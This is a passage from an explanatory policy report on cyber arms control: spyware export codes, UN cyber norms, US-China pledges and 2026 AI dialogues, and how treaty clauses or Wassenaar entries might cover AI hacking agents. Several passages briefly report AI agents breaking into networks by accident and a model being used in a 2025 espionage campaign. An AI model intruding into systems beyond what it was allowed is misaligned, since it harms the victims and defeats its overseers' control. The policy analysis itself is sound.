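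The main difficulty in judging the controls' effect is that nobody knows how many countries would have bought the tools without them. Demand was already growing, partly because the spread of encrypted messaging made ordinary wiretaps less useful to police. Without controls, the number of countries might have reached 100 sooner, or it might have been the same. Researchers could learn more by tracking whether particular buyers went without spyware, bought it elsewhere or paid more after a licence refusal. Governments hold much of the information needed for this but rarely publish it.

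### Do the codes legitimise spyware?

Some critics think the Pall Mall Process does harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN human rights expert, told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use". On this view, governments that once hid their purchases can now describe them as responsible. The definition of irresponsible use makes this possible because it refers to domestic law, international law, human rights and the stability of cyberspace but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. A government could defend hacking that violates human rights by citing a domestic law that permits it.

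Paulus warns that if more governments come to see buying as acceptable, demand will grow and the money will support companies that may also sell to abusive governments. A government that buys responsibly can also become abusive after an election and still have the tools. Critics fear that blacklisted companies such as NSO could use the process to repair their reputations. Diplomats reply that companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries will not be consulted.

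Paulus defends the process, saying that drafting the Code started new debates within governments about their use of hacking tools. The organisers asked each government to complete a survey of its existing practices, and foreign ministries had to consult other ministries and agencies to answer it. The Code's supporters also include Greece, Hungary and Poland, where governments have abused spyware. Such governments, along with Britain and France, would probably have stayed away from a code that recognised no legitimate use of hacking tools.

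Both sides may be right. Governments were buying spyware long before 2024, and critics have not shown that the Code led any of them to buy more. But the debates Paulus describes took place inside governments, and such debates can end without any change in policy. The Code asks each supporter to prepare a public position on responsible use where relevant. If those positions ruled out particular targets, such as journalists or opposition politicians, courts and voters could hold governments to them. Positions that only repeated that all use must be lawful and necessary would support Ní Aoláin's charge.

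## What have UN negotiations on state cyber operations achieved?

The United Nations has discussed state cyber operations since 1998, long before the Pall Mall codes addressed the hacking tools that governments buy. Its members have agreed on eleven voluntary norms, on the principle that international law applies in cyberspace, and on a permanent forum for further talks. They have not agreed on any new binding limit on state cyber operations, and attacks on the infrastructure that the norms are meant to protect have continued.

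### From Russia's 1998 proposal to the 2015 norms

In 1998 Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity. According to RUSI, Russia wanted to limit American military use of a technology in which it was far behind. Other states did not accept the proposal, so Russia suggested that a group of experts study the subject under the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security.

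Six Groups of Governmental Experts met between 2004 and 2021. Each usually had 15 to 20 members, nominated by governments. They met in private and could issue a report only if they all agreed. The first group failed because of American opposition. The second, in 2010, agreed on little more than a short work programme. The 2013 group accepted that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, and the 2015 group agreed on the eleven norms. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the 2015 group's report.

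The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report. A year later the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions, as MP-IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* recounts. The United States backed a sixth expert group, while Russia backed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any UN member could join. Critics had long complained that the expert groups were secretive and exclusive. Both bodies reached agreement in 2021, but RUSI still regards the 2015 norms as the high point of the UN talks.

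### Norms on infrastructure, response teams and malicious tools

Three of the eleven norms deal most directly with restraint. Under one, a state should not conduct or "knowingly support" cyber activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or impairs its service to the public. However, the norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government that considers an attack lawful, perhaps because it regards the target as military, can therefore say that the norm does not apply. The wording also leaves unclear whether the norm covers pre-positioning, because malware that a state has planted but not triggered has not yet damaged anything.

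Another norm protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims contain an attack and repair their systems. States should not harm the systems of another country's authorised teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Medics in war have a similar protection, which they lose if they fight. The norm protects a small class of targets whatever tool the attacker uses, whereas the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software depends on how a program works.

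Under the norm on tools, states "should seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques". ICT, or information and communications technology, is the UN's usual term for anything digital. Export controls are one way to follow this norm. But states are expected only to try, and the norm neither defines which tools are malicious nor stops a government from developing its own.

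### What the negotiators left out

The negotiators could agree on these norms partly because they left out espionage. An expert from any major power could have blocked a report that restricted spying, whereas the adopted norms required those powers to give up much less.

As a result, some of the most serious operations fall outside the norms. Storm-0558 probably breached none of the eleven norms when it stole the State Department's emails in 2023. No norm mentions cyber espionage, although Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* lists it among the activities the norms discourage.

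The groups also left out privacy and data protection, arguing that these were not matters of international security. The law of armed conflict was harder to leave out. Russia and China argued that any direct reference to it would legitimise fighting in cyberspace, which they said should be a "zone of peace". As a compromise, the 2015 group's report mentions four principles taken from that law: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones). It does not say where they come from, and it keeps them out of the list of norms. According to RUSI, some Western governments were content with this vagueness because it left them freer to act.

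### The dispute over a treaty

Russia has never dropped its original aim of a treaty. In 2023 it submitted an updated outline for a UN convention on "international information security" with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. The basic argument for a treaty is that a state can ignore a voluntary norm without breaking any law. Pytlak reports that most UN members, Western countries in particular, oppose binding measures and consider the existing framework sufficient.

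RUSI gives several reasons for the opposition. The United States and its allies distrust the idea because it came from Russia, and they suspect Moscow wants a treaty that would also restrict speech. The technology is also still changing quickly, and nobody has found an acceptable way to verify compliance.

The dispute nearly prevented agreement on the working group's annual report in July 2023. Supporters of a treaty wanted the text to mention their proposal more often, while opponents wanted fewer mentions and less time for the subject at future meetings. Delegates compromised by putting the references in footnotes. That December the General Assembly voted 161 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to set up a permanent body once the working group had finished. The vote did not settle whether there should be a treaty.

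Few governments have explained what they think existing law requires, which weakens the claim that it is enough. By October 2026 only 37 states had published a position, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. About 30 had done so by the end of 2023. States still disagree about sovereignty, about when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, and about "due diligence", a state's duty to stop others from using its territory to cause harm abroad. Treaty negotiators would face the same disagreements, and a binding text that avoided them might restrain states no more than the norms do.

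### The working group and the Global Mechanism

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 3,210 statements by states across the group's eleven sessions and finds that the group made some of its most concrete progress on confidence-building measures.

The group's main confidence-building measure is a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts, which opened in May 2024. A government that traces an attack to servers in another country can look up whom to ask about it, and the UN periodically tests whether the contacts respond. RUSI considers the group's measures largely symbolic, because most UN members are unlikely ever to attack one another and the few that might can't use the measures to deal with each other directly.

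The group adopted no new norms, though states proposed two, on access to information technology and on countermeasures. It did produce a voluntary checklist for implementing the existing norms, but RUSI describes the checklist's requirements as minimal and gives the example of acknowledging receipt of a message. In the UN OEWG's final report, states recalled their earlier agreement that they "should be guided" in their use of ICT, which is about as close as the text comes to an obligation.

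The most important result was a permanent successor to the earlier bodies, usually called the Global Mechanism. According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, it holds a plenary meeting every year and has two smaller thematic groups, with a review conference provisionally planned for 2031. Because it has no end date, states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years. However, it still decides by consensus, so one government can block a new norm.

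Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls the agreement a major achievement but warns that the concessions made to reach it raise serious concerns. Meyer describes a concession on who may attend. Canada and Chile, supported by 42 states, wanted governments to explain publicly why they objected to a company or campaign group attending, with a majority vote to settle cases that talks could not. Under the final rules, the objecting state gives its reasons only if it wishes, and the chair then has up to three months to seek a solution. Limits on company attendance could matter for AI because the companies that run the models have information that governments lack. For example, Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign.

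The Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows that states were still arguing about procedure. López had appointed the leaders of the two smaller groups, but some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, said that the members should choose them. Australia and Egypt lead the group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group meant to help countries build up their defences.

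### Have states kept the norms?

In December 2015, the same month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over this attack and others. Russia denies involvement. If the charges are correct, the attack clearly breached the infrastructure norm, because the hackers deliberately shut off a civilian service.

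The 2023 attack on Kyivstar is harder to judge. The company provides phone and internet service to more than half of Ukraine's population, and Britain's defence ministry called the attack one of the most disruptive on Ukrainian networks since the full-scale invasion. Ukraine blamed Russian military intelligence. But the two countries were at war, and under the law of armed conflict a telephone network that an army also uses may be a lawful target. An attacker could still break that law by causing excessive harm to civilians. The norm covers only unlawful activity, so deciding whether Russia breached it requires settling the legal question that UN negotiators have avoided.

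Pre-positioning may be the most common problem. In February 2024 the United States and its allies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China rejects the accusation. Meyer thinks states widely place malware in rivals' civilian infrastructure, and cites this as evidence that they often honour the norms "in the breach". China could answer that even if the accusation were true, nothing had been damaged.

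In these cases, the norms did not stop some capable states from doing what they wanted. The cases can't show how many attacks the norms prevented, because governments rarely announce that they have decided against an attack. It is harder to judge whether states respect the norm on response teams, because attacks on those teams are less well documented. The number of countries buying spyware is discouraging for the norm on tools, but under that norm states are expected only to make an effort.

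### Norms as a basis for complaint

Defenders of the norms reply that breaches do not make them useless. Before 2015, a government that complained about a cyberattack had to argue about what the rules were, but now it can point to a text that the accused state has endorsed. Meyer expects the Global Mechanism to give states an opportunity to "call out violations", and RUSI argues that norms create a framework for long-term stability even if states often break them.

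Russia denied the blackout charges and did not claim a right to turn off another country's electricity, which is consistent with this view. But the denial is weak evidence that the norm had any influence, because governments also deny covert operations that no norm forbids.

*A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) argues that the norms' effect depends mainly on whether governments put them into practice. More governments now publicly name the states they hold responsible for attacks, but Pytlak finds it unclear whether this has improved accountability. ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation that Meyer advises, has proposed regular peer reviews like those of the UN Human Rights Council, in which states examine one another's records. A review could embarrass a government that had promised to protect response teams and then attacked one, but it would be less useful if the government denied the attack.

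RUSI cites a more encouraging precedent, the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement among states that want to stop missiles from spreading. Its members have seldom broken the rules. They share intelligence about compliance and agree that the spread of missiles is dangerous. The UN talks lack both advantages because they include the states that are hacking one another.

### What states said about AI in 2026

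The 2015 norms do not mention AI, and the working group's final report mentions it mainly as something to protect. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, the report called for ensuring the safety and security of AI systems and their training data.

By July 2026 the discussion had moved on to what AI can do for attackers. At the Global Mechanism's first meeting, speakers including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a "force multiplier". They said it automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks, produces convincing fraudulent messages in bulk and makes hacking easier for groups with few resources. The tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 support most of these claims. Some states also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on governing AI.

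That other work is at an early stage. The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as a possible step towards a permanent forum, but points to the great powers' reluctance to write norms together. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that many of the discussions in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns. A commercial AI model that can break into networks may fall outside both forums, because the Mechanism may leave AI to the AI talks and the military talks may exclude civilian products.

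In September 2026, UNIDIR published a study by Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, on how the cyber talks can inform future discussions of military AI. Lopez Conte looks for areas where states' views already converge, and for lessons about cooperation, accountability and building confidence.

Some of the cyber norms would apply to AI agents with little change. A state should not shut down a foreign hospital's computers or attack response teams, whatever tools it uses. Accidents are harder to address because the infrastructure norm covers damage that a state causes intentionally or an operation that it knowingly supports. If a government's own AI agent damaged a foreign power grid by accident, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the government could say that it didn't intend or know about the attack, and the victim would find little in the 2015 wording to counter that.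 A norm for AI agents would also have to include the precautions a state should take before running one.

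## What have the United States and China been able to agree about cyber operations and AI?

The United States and China can block each other at the UN, but they have also negotiated directly. In 2015 each promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell around that time, for several reasons, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials also say the two sides reached an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but China's accounts of the meeting do not mention it.

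### The September 2015 pledge

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in Washington on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...". Both governments published the promise in almost the same words.

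Because of the condition about intent, the pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. A Chinese spy agency could still steal the design of an American fighter jet for China's air force, and the US National Security Agency could still break into a Chinese telecoms company to gather intelligence. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers had taken personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials suspected China, but the pledge would not have forbidden the theft, because such records are useful for spying rather than for business. The pledge also did not cover breaking into power grids to prepare for a later attack.

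The United States gave up little, since it maintained that it never stole secrets for its companies. China also denied doing this, but in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies including Westinghouse and US Steel. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used the trade secrets they stole. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate, and the administration held back the sanctions.

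This sequence suggests that the threat helped produce the pledge. The sanctions would have hit companies that wanted access to American markets, and they would have spoiled a visit that Xi wanted to go well.

The 2015 agreement combined a limit on the use of cyber operations with confidence-building measures. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

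### FireEye's count of intrusions

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, the best-known attempt to measure what happened next. It covers 262 network compromises since early 2013 that FireEye attributed to 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Of the compromises, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries. The number active each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

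Most of that decline came before the pledge. FireEye found that it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. It also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015.

FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mainly on its customers' networks and in the break-ins it investigated. Companies often took months to notice an intruder, so the count for early 2016 probably missed some intrusions. This would exaggerate the drop after the pledge, but not the drop before it. The count also did not measure how much the intruders took, and it combined all kinds of spying, although the pledge forbade only theft for commercial advantage.

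### Why did the intrusions fall?

The decline began in 2014, before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it, but American pressure might have. A security company had publicly identified a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, and the United States charged the five officers just before the decline began. On this view, the pledge formalised a decline that the public exposure and the charges had already started.

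Changes inside the Chinese military may also explain the decline. Xi was conducting an anti-corruption campaign in the army, where some hackers were thought to be selling stolen secrets privately. At the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. The campaign fits the timing of the early decline, but the reorganisation came too late to have caused it. FireEye attributed the decline to both these changes and American pressure.

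Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. Commercial spying increasingly moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers and contractors were generally more careful. FireEye itself described the threat as smaller in volume but more focused. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after it was announced.

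Better concealment probably does not explain the whole decline. In 2017 and 2018 the US intelligence agencies, which have sources that a security company lacks, still reported Chinese activity at volumes "significantly lower" than before the pledge. The pledge may have helped keep activity down for about two years, but no published evidence separates its effect from the effects of the other causes.

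### American findings that China broke the pledge

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking that included stealing trade secrets about satellite navigation from the American company Trimble in January 2016, four months after the pledge. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the theft, so it did not establish a breach of the pledge.

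The accusations became more direct in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative reported that China was still hacking American companies for commercial information, and the administration used the report to justify tariffs. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year. In December prosecutors charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to hack companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. The Justice Department said this campaign violated the pledge. China denied the accusation.

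If Joyce's dating is right, Chinese restraint weakened as the trade dispute grew. China may have kept the promise while it valued good relations with Washington, and lost a reason to keep it once the United States imposed tariffs anyway. Alternatively, investigators may have been only then uncovering older operations, since the campaign described in December dated back to 2014.

The pledge had no procedure for settling such a dispute. The United States could present its evidence in court, but it could not compel China to answer. Its case also depended on showing what the hackers intended, which is hard in cases like the Equifax theft. Prosecutors alleged that those hackers took both the company's database designs, which are trade secrets, and personal data useful to spies.

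### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The first AI agreement between the two countries was much narrower. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House account.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI systems may still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and the two leaders did not set out a way to check that a person was in control. Neither government was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by making the promise.

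Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* reports that little further cooperation followed. The two governments had already held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials went to discuss the risks of AI, while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the two sides expected to have different conversations.

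### What each side wanted from new talks

Xi and President Donald Trump returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef and poultry sales but does not mention AI. According to Asia Times, Trump publicly confirmed the plan in July, after Reuters had reported it, and the proposed topics include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In August, the Chinese foreign ministry also raised the possibility that AI models could attack such infrastructure.

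Washington had proposed asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to an unnamed source cited in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year had made the talks more urgent. Washington also worried that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

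AI laboratories hold the records needed to detect misuse, but a warning detailed enough to stop an attack might also reveal an unpatched vulnerability. The laboratories are also competitors, and the White House had accused one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of copying an Anthropic model by training on its outputs. Self-policing by laboratories also would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

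China's conditions appeared to include outside supervision of US AI companies. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television demanded that the United States first prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. A promise by those companies to police themselves might not satisfy this demand, although the post was not a formal government position.

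China also wanted access to advanced chips. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that Beijing hoped to use the September summit to revisit American export controls. In May, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade and export controls. Carnegie's analysis urges Washington to reject any trade of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. So far, the United States has moved away from what China wanted, tightening its chip restrictions in November.

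### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, the American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and an incident channel.

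The two governments used different names for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept "artificial intelligence". The difference does not seem to affect the agreement's scope, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if the term came to mean only systems more capable than people, Washington could argue that the agreement did not cover an ordinary hacking agent.

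ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. They match closely, except that the next exchange is promised "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

China's account of the leaders' meeting is more ambitious than the White House's. China said that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control, whereas the White House described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

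At the summit, the two governments also made a promise on military communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they planned to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum could help if a cyber operation alarmed either military, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

### The November 2026 Shenzhen understanding

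Bessent described larger plans for the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The day after the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In the broader one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the narrower one, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The broader version would require a person to take part even in small decisions,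 such as which computer a military hacking agent should attack next, while the narrower one would leave those decisions to the agent.

China published neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention them either, though it reports that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation.

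The omission does not prove that Xi refused. Chinese wording has moved closer to American wording before. In May, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted, only the White House said that relations should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", but by November Xi was using both words. Still, an American official would struggle to accuse China of breaking a promise that China has never published. The 2015 pledge was stronger in this respect because both governments had endorsed the same sentence.

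The understanding would restrain few cyber operations even if China confirmed it. Humans were "involved" in the 2025 espionage campaign because they did part of the work, and stealing files is unlikely to count as a major military action. The AI agents that broke into companies by accident in 2026 belonged to businesses, not armies. The understanding would matter more for a wartime attack on a power grid, which it could require an officer to approve. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in late November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

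### What the 2026 agreements leave out

The governments have not announced which incidents would trigger a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, an American company's AI agent might break into a small Chinese firm during a test and take a few hundred records. If this requires a warning, Washington may have to report its companies' embarrassing mistakes regularly. If warnings are required only for serious damage, they may come too late to help.

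A government also cannot warn the other about an incident until it learns of it. Anthropic, for example, took months to find some of its own incidents. An incident channel would therefore work better if companies had to monitor their agents and report accidents quickly, but the September announcements do not require this.

The two governments have not publicly said who will staff the channel, or whether technical specialists will be on call at all hours. A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

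The two countries also lack a way to verify each other's explanations of cyber incidents. If China told the United States that an AI system had broken into an American water company by accident, American investigators would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. Sharing the system's logs would make the claim easier to check, but the logs might expose other targets or the methods of a secret programme, and China could alter them before sharing them.

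None of the 2026 agreements limits the models either country may build, the exploits it may hold or the networks it may spy on. The 2015 pledge did prohibit one kind of espionage, the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The two countries have found it easier to cooperate on crime, and Xi said in Shenzhen that their joint work against online fraud had produced results.

### Confidence-building measures, not arms control

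Lonergan assesses the September agreements as confidence-building measures, like those the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War. She argues that they are not arms control, because they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and have no verification or enforcement.

AI agents create an obvious use for hotlines between the two governments. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese power utility by mistake, Beijing might suspect the US military and prepare to retaliate. A quick call could at least give Chinese officials a reason to wait, and the company could help them stop the agent. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China acknowledged this sort of danger, warning that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

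Talks can also be useful without producing an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks help the US government learn where Chinese AI is heading and where it is weak. Chinese officials can learn about American AI in the same way, which may be why both governments are willing to attend. Carnegie's analysts see better prospects than in 2024, partly because Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's.

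The channel's value depends on both sides using it when relations are bad. The two countries held the ministerial talks created in 2015 only a few times before reorganising them in 2017 and then letting them lapse. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would give officials some practice and show each side whether the other's warnings were reliable. Neither government has published a record of such an exchange, and China's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention the channel.

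Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled. The summit is unlikely to produce a wider agreement on AI, because the United States has urged the G20 not to regulate it. But the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. That plan could set the missing thresholds and procedures, though neither government has said whether it will cover AI.

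## How could an agreement define the AI systems it covers?

None of the 2026 agreements between the United States and China limits AI models, so the two governments have not had to define which models to cover. Drafters could base a definition on what a system was designed for, how well it hacks, how much computing power went into training it, how independently it works, or what someone uses it against. Definitions based on design or use would stay valid longest, but they would leave the most capable general-purpose models unrestricted. Numerical thresholds could cover those models but would need frequent revision.

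*Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa, 2026) argues that cyber capabilities are combinations of technical and human components rather than discrete weapons. An AI hacking agent fits this description because it combines a model, a program that connects the model to tools, a set of instructions, a budget and usually a person who chooses the target. A definition based on only one of these components can fail when another changes.

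No government has proposed the clauses below, which are illustrations.

| Basis of the definition | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Special design | Exporters need a licence for any AI system specially designed or modified to break into computer systems. |
| Measured capability | Developers may not release an AI system that completes the agreed test attack in at least half of its attempts. |
| Training compute | Exporters need a licence for the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. |
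| Autonomy | States shall not deploy an AI system that breaks into networks without a person approving each step. |
| Forbidden target | States shall not use AI systems to disrupt hospitals, power grids or emergency response teams. |

### Special design for intrusion

An agreement could follow the Wassenaar approach and cover AI systems specially designed for offensive cyber operations. That would include an agent that a spyware company built for police forces, but also a model that a security firm trained to attack its clients' networks with their permission, because the two would be trained in much the same way. Bratus and colleagues raised the same objection to Wassenaar's 2013 rules.

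Because the clause covers only specially designed models, it would miss general-purpose models that learned to write exploits while learning to program. Its wording would not go out of date quickly, since it contains no numerical threshold. But as general-purpose models improved, fewer attackers would need a specially designed model.

### Five items under the current Wassenaar wording

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page shows that members last amended the lists in December 2025. But the main wording on intrusion software has not changed since 2017, when members narrowed the controls and exempted security work. A company might develop a general-purpose model that can write exploits, then make a version specially trained to do so.

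| Item | Does exporting it require a licence? | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the general-purpose model | Probably not | Whether weights are software or technology |
| The same model fine-tuned to write exploits | Probably, unless the company publishes the weights | What the company trained it to do |
| Agent software that directs implants | Yes, under 4.D.4, unless it is publicly available | Whether the agent is itself intrusion software |
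| Remote access to the fine-tuned model | Not in the United States; elsewhere it varies | Whether use without a download is an export |
| A model-written vulnerability report sent to the software's maker | No | Little, if the maker will fix the flaw |

The general-purpose weights probably fall outside 4.D.4, which covers only software "specially designed or modified" to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software. Weights also may not count as software. The list defines software as programs, or instructions that a computer can execute, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations.

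If weights are technology instead, they might fall under 4.E.1.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software and has no "specially designed" condition. Unlike 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.b, it does not refer to a general note that limits those entries to technology "required" for a controlled item. A lawyer could therefore argue that 4.E.1.c covers any unpublished weights that contain the know-how to write exploits. Officials would probably reject this reading because it would cover almost every advanced model.

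Fine-tuning makes it much more likely that a model needs a licence. A company that trains a model to write exploits that defeat protections has modified it for the "generation" of intrusion software. If the weights count as technology rather than software, 4.E.1.c probably covers them. The company might reply that it trained the model only to find vulnerabilities, which the entries do not mention.

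Publishing the weights would remove the requirement, because the Wassenaar Arrangement exempts material that anyone may pass on freely. But some open-weight models have licences that restrict who may use or redistribute them, and lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption covers those models.

Agent software that directs implants is the clearest case for control, because "command and control" in 4.D.4 applies whether a person or a model chooses the next command. A general-purpose agent program would probably not qualify. Claude Code, for example, did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, but Anthropic had designed it for programmers.

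American guidance makes an odd exception for programs that are themselves intrusion software and also direct other intrusion software. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) classifies such programs only as intrusion software, which these entries do not control. An agent that directed implants from the attacker's own server would therefore need a licence, while one that hid on a victim's machine and directed them from there might not. American rules on arms exports could still apply to the hidden agent if it was a military product. An agent that encrypts its communications may fall under the older encryption controls instead of 4.D.4.

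Governments disagree most about remote access. BIS advises that running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, and the same reasoning would apply to a model. Bromley and Brockmann report that states differ on who the exporter is, which step requires a licence, and whether using software without downloading it counts as an export. According to WorldECR, Germany requires a licence earlier, when a company uploads controlled software to a server. The EU is preparing common guidelines.

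Even in the United States, a customer might ask the model to write a control server and then download it. That download could be an export of controlled software, but the rules do not settle whether the exporter is the company that runs the model or the customer who requested the program. The Wassenaar list also controls technical assistance, but its drafters were thinking of human consultants, and lawyers could argue over whether a model that teaches a customer to build spyware provides it.

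The report to the software's maker is exempt as vulnerability disclosure, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. BIS confirms that a researcher may privately send a foreign vendor both the exploit and an explanation of it.

But governments disagree about whether the same exploit would need a licence if the researcher sold it to someone else. BIS reads the entries as not controlling exploits, and according to Just Security, the negotiators intended this. Yet an official from another government told Bromley and Brockmann that the entries do cover exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, and a company that sells exploits agreed. The members have therefore adopted the same text without agreeing on whether it covers exploits, which are among the most important hacking tools.

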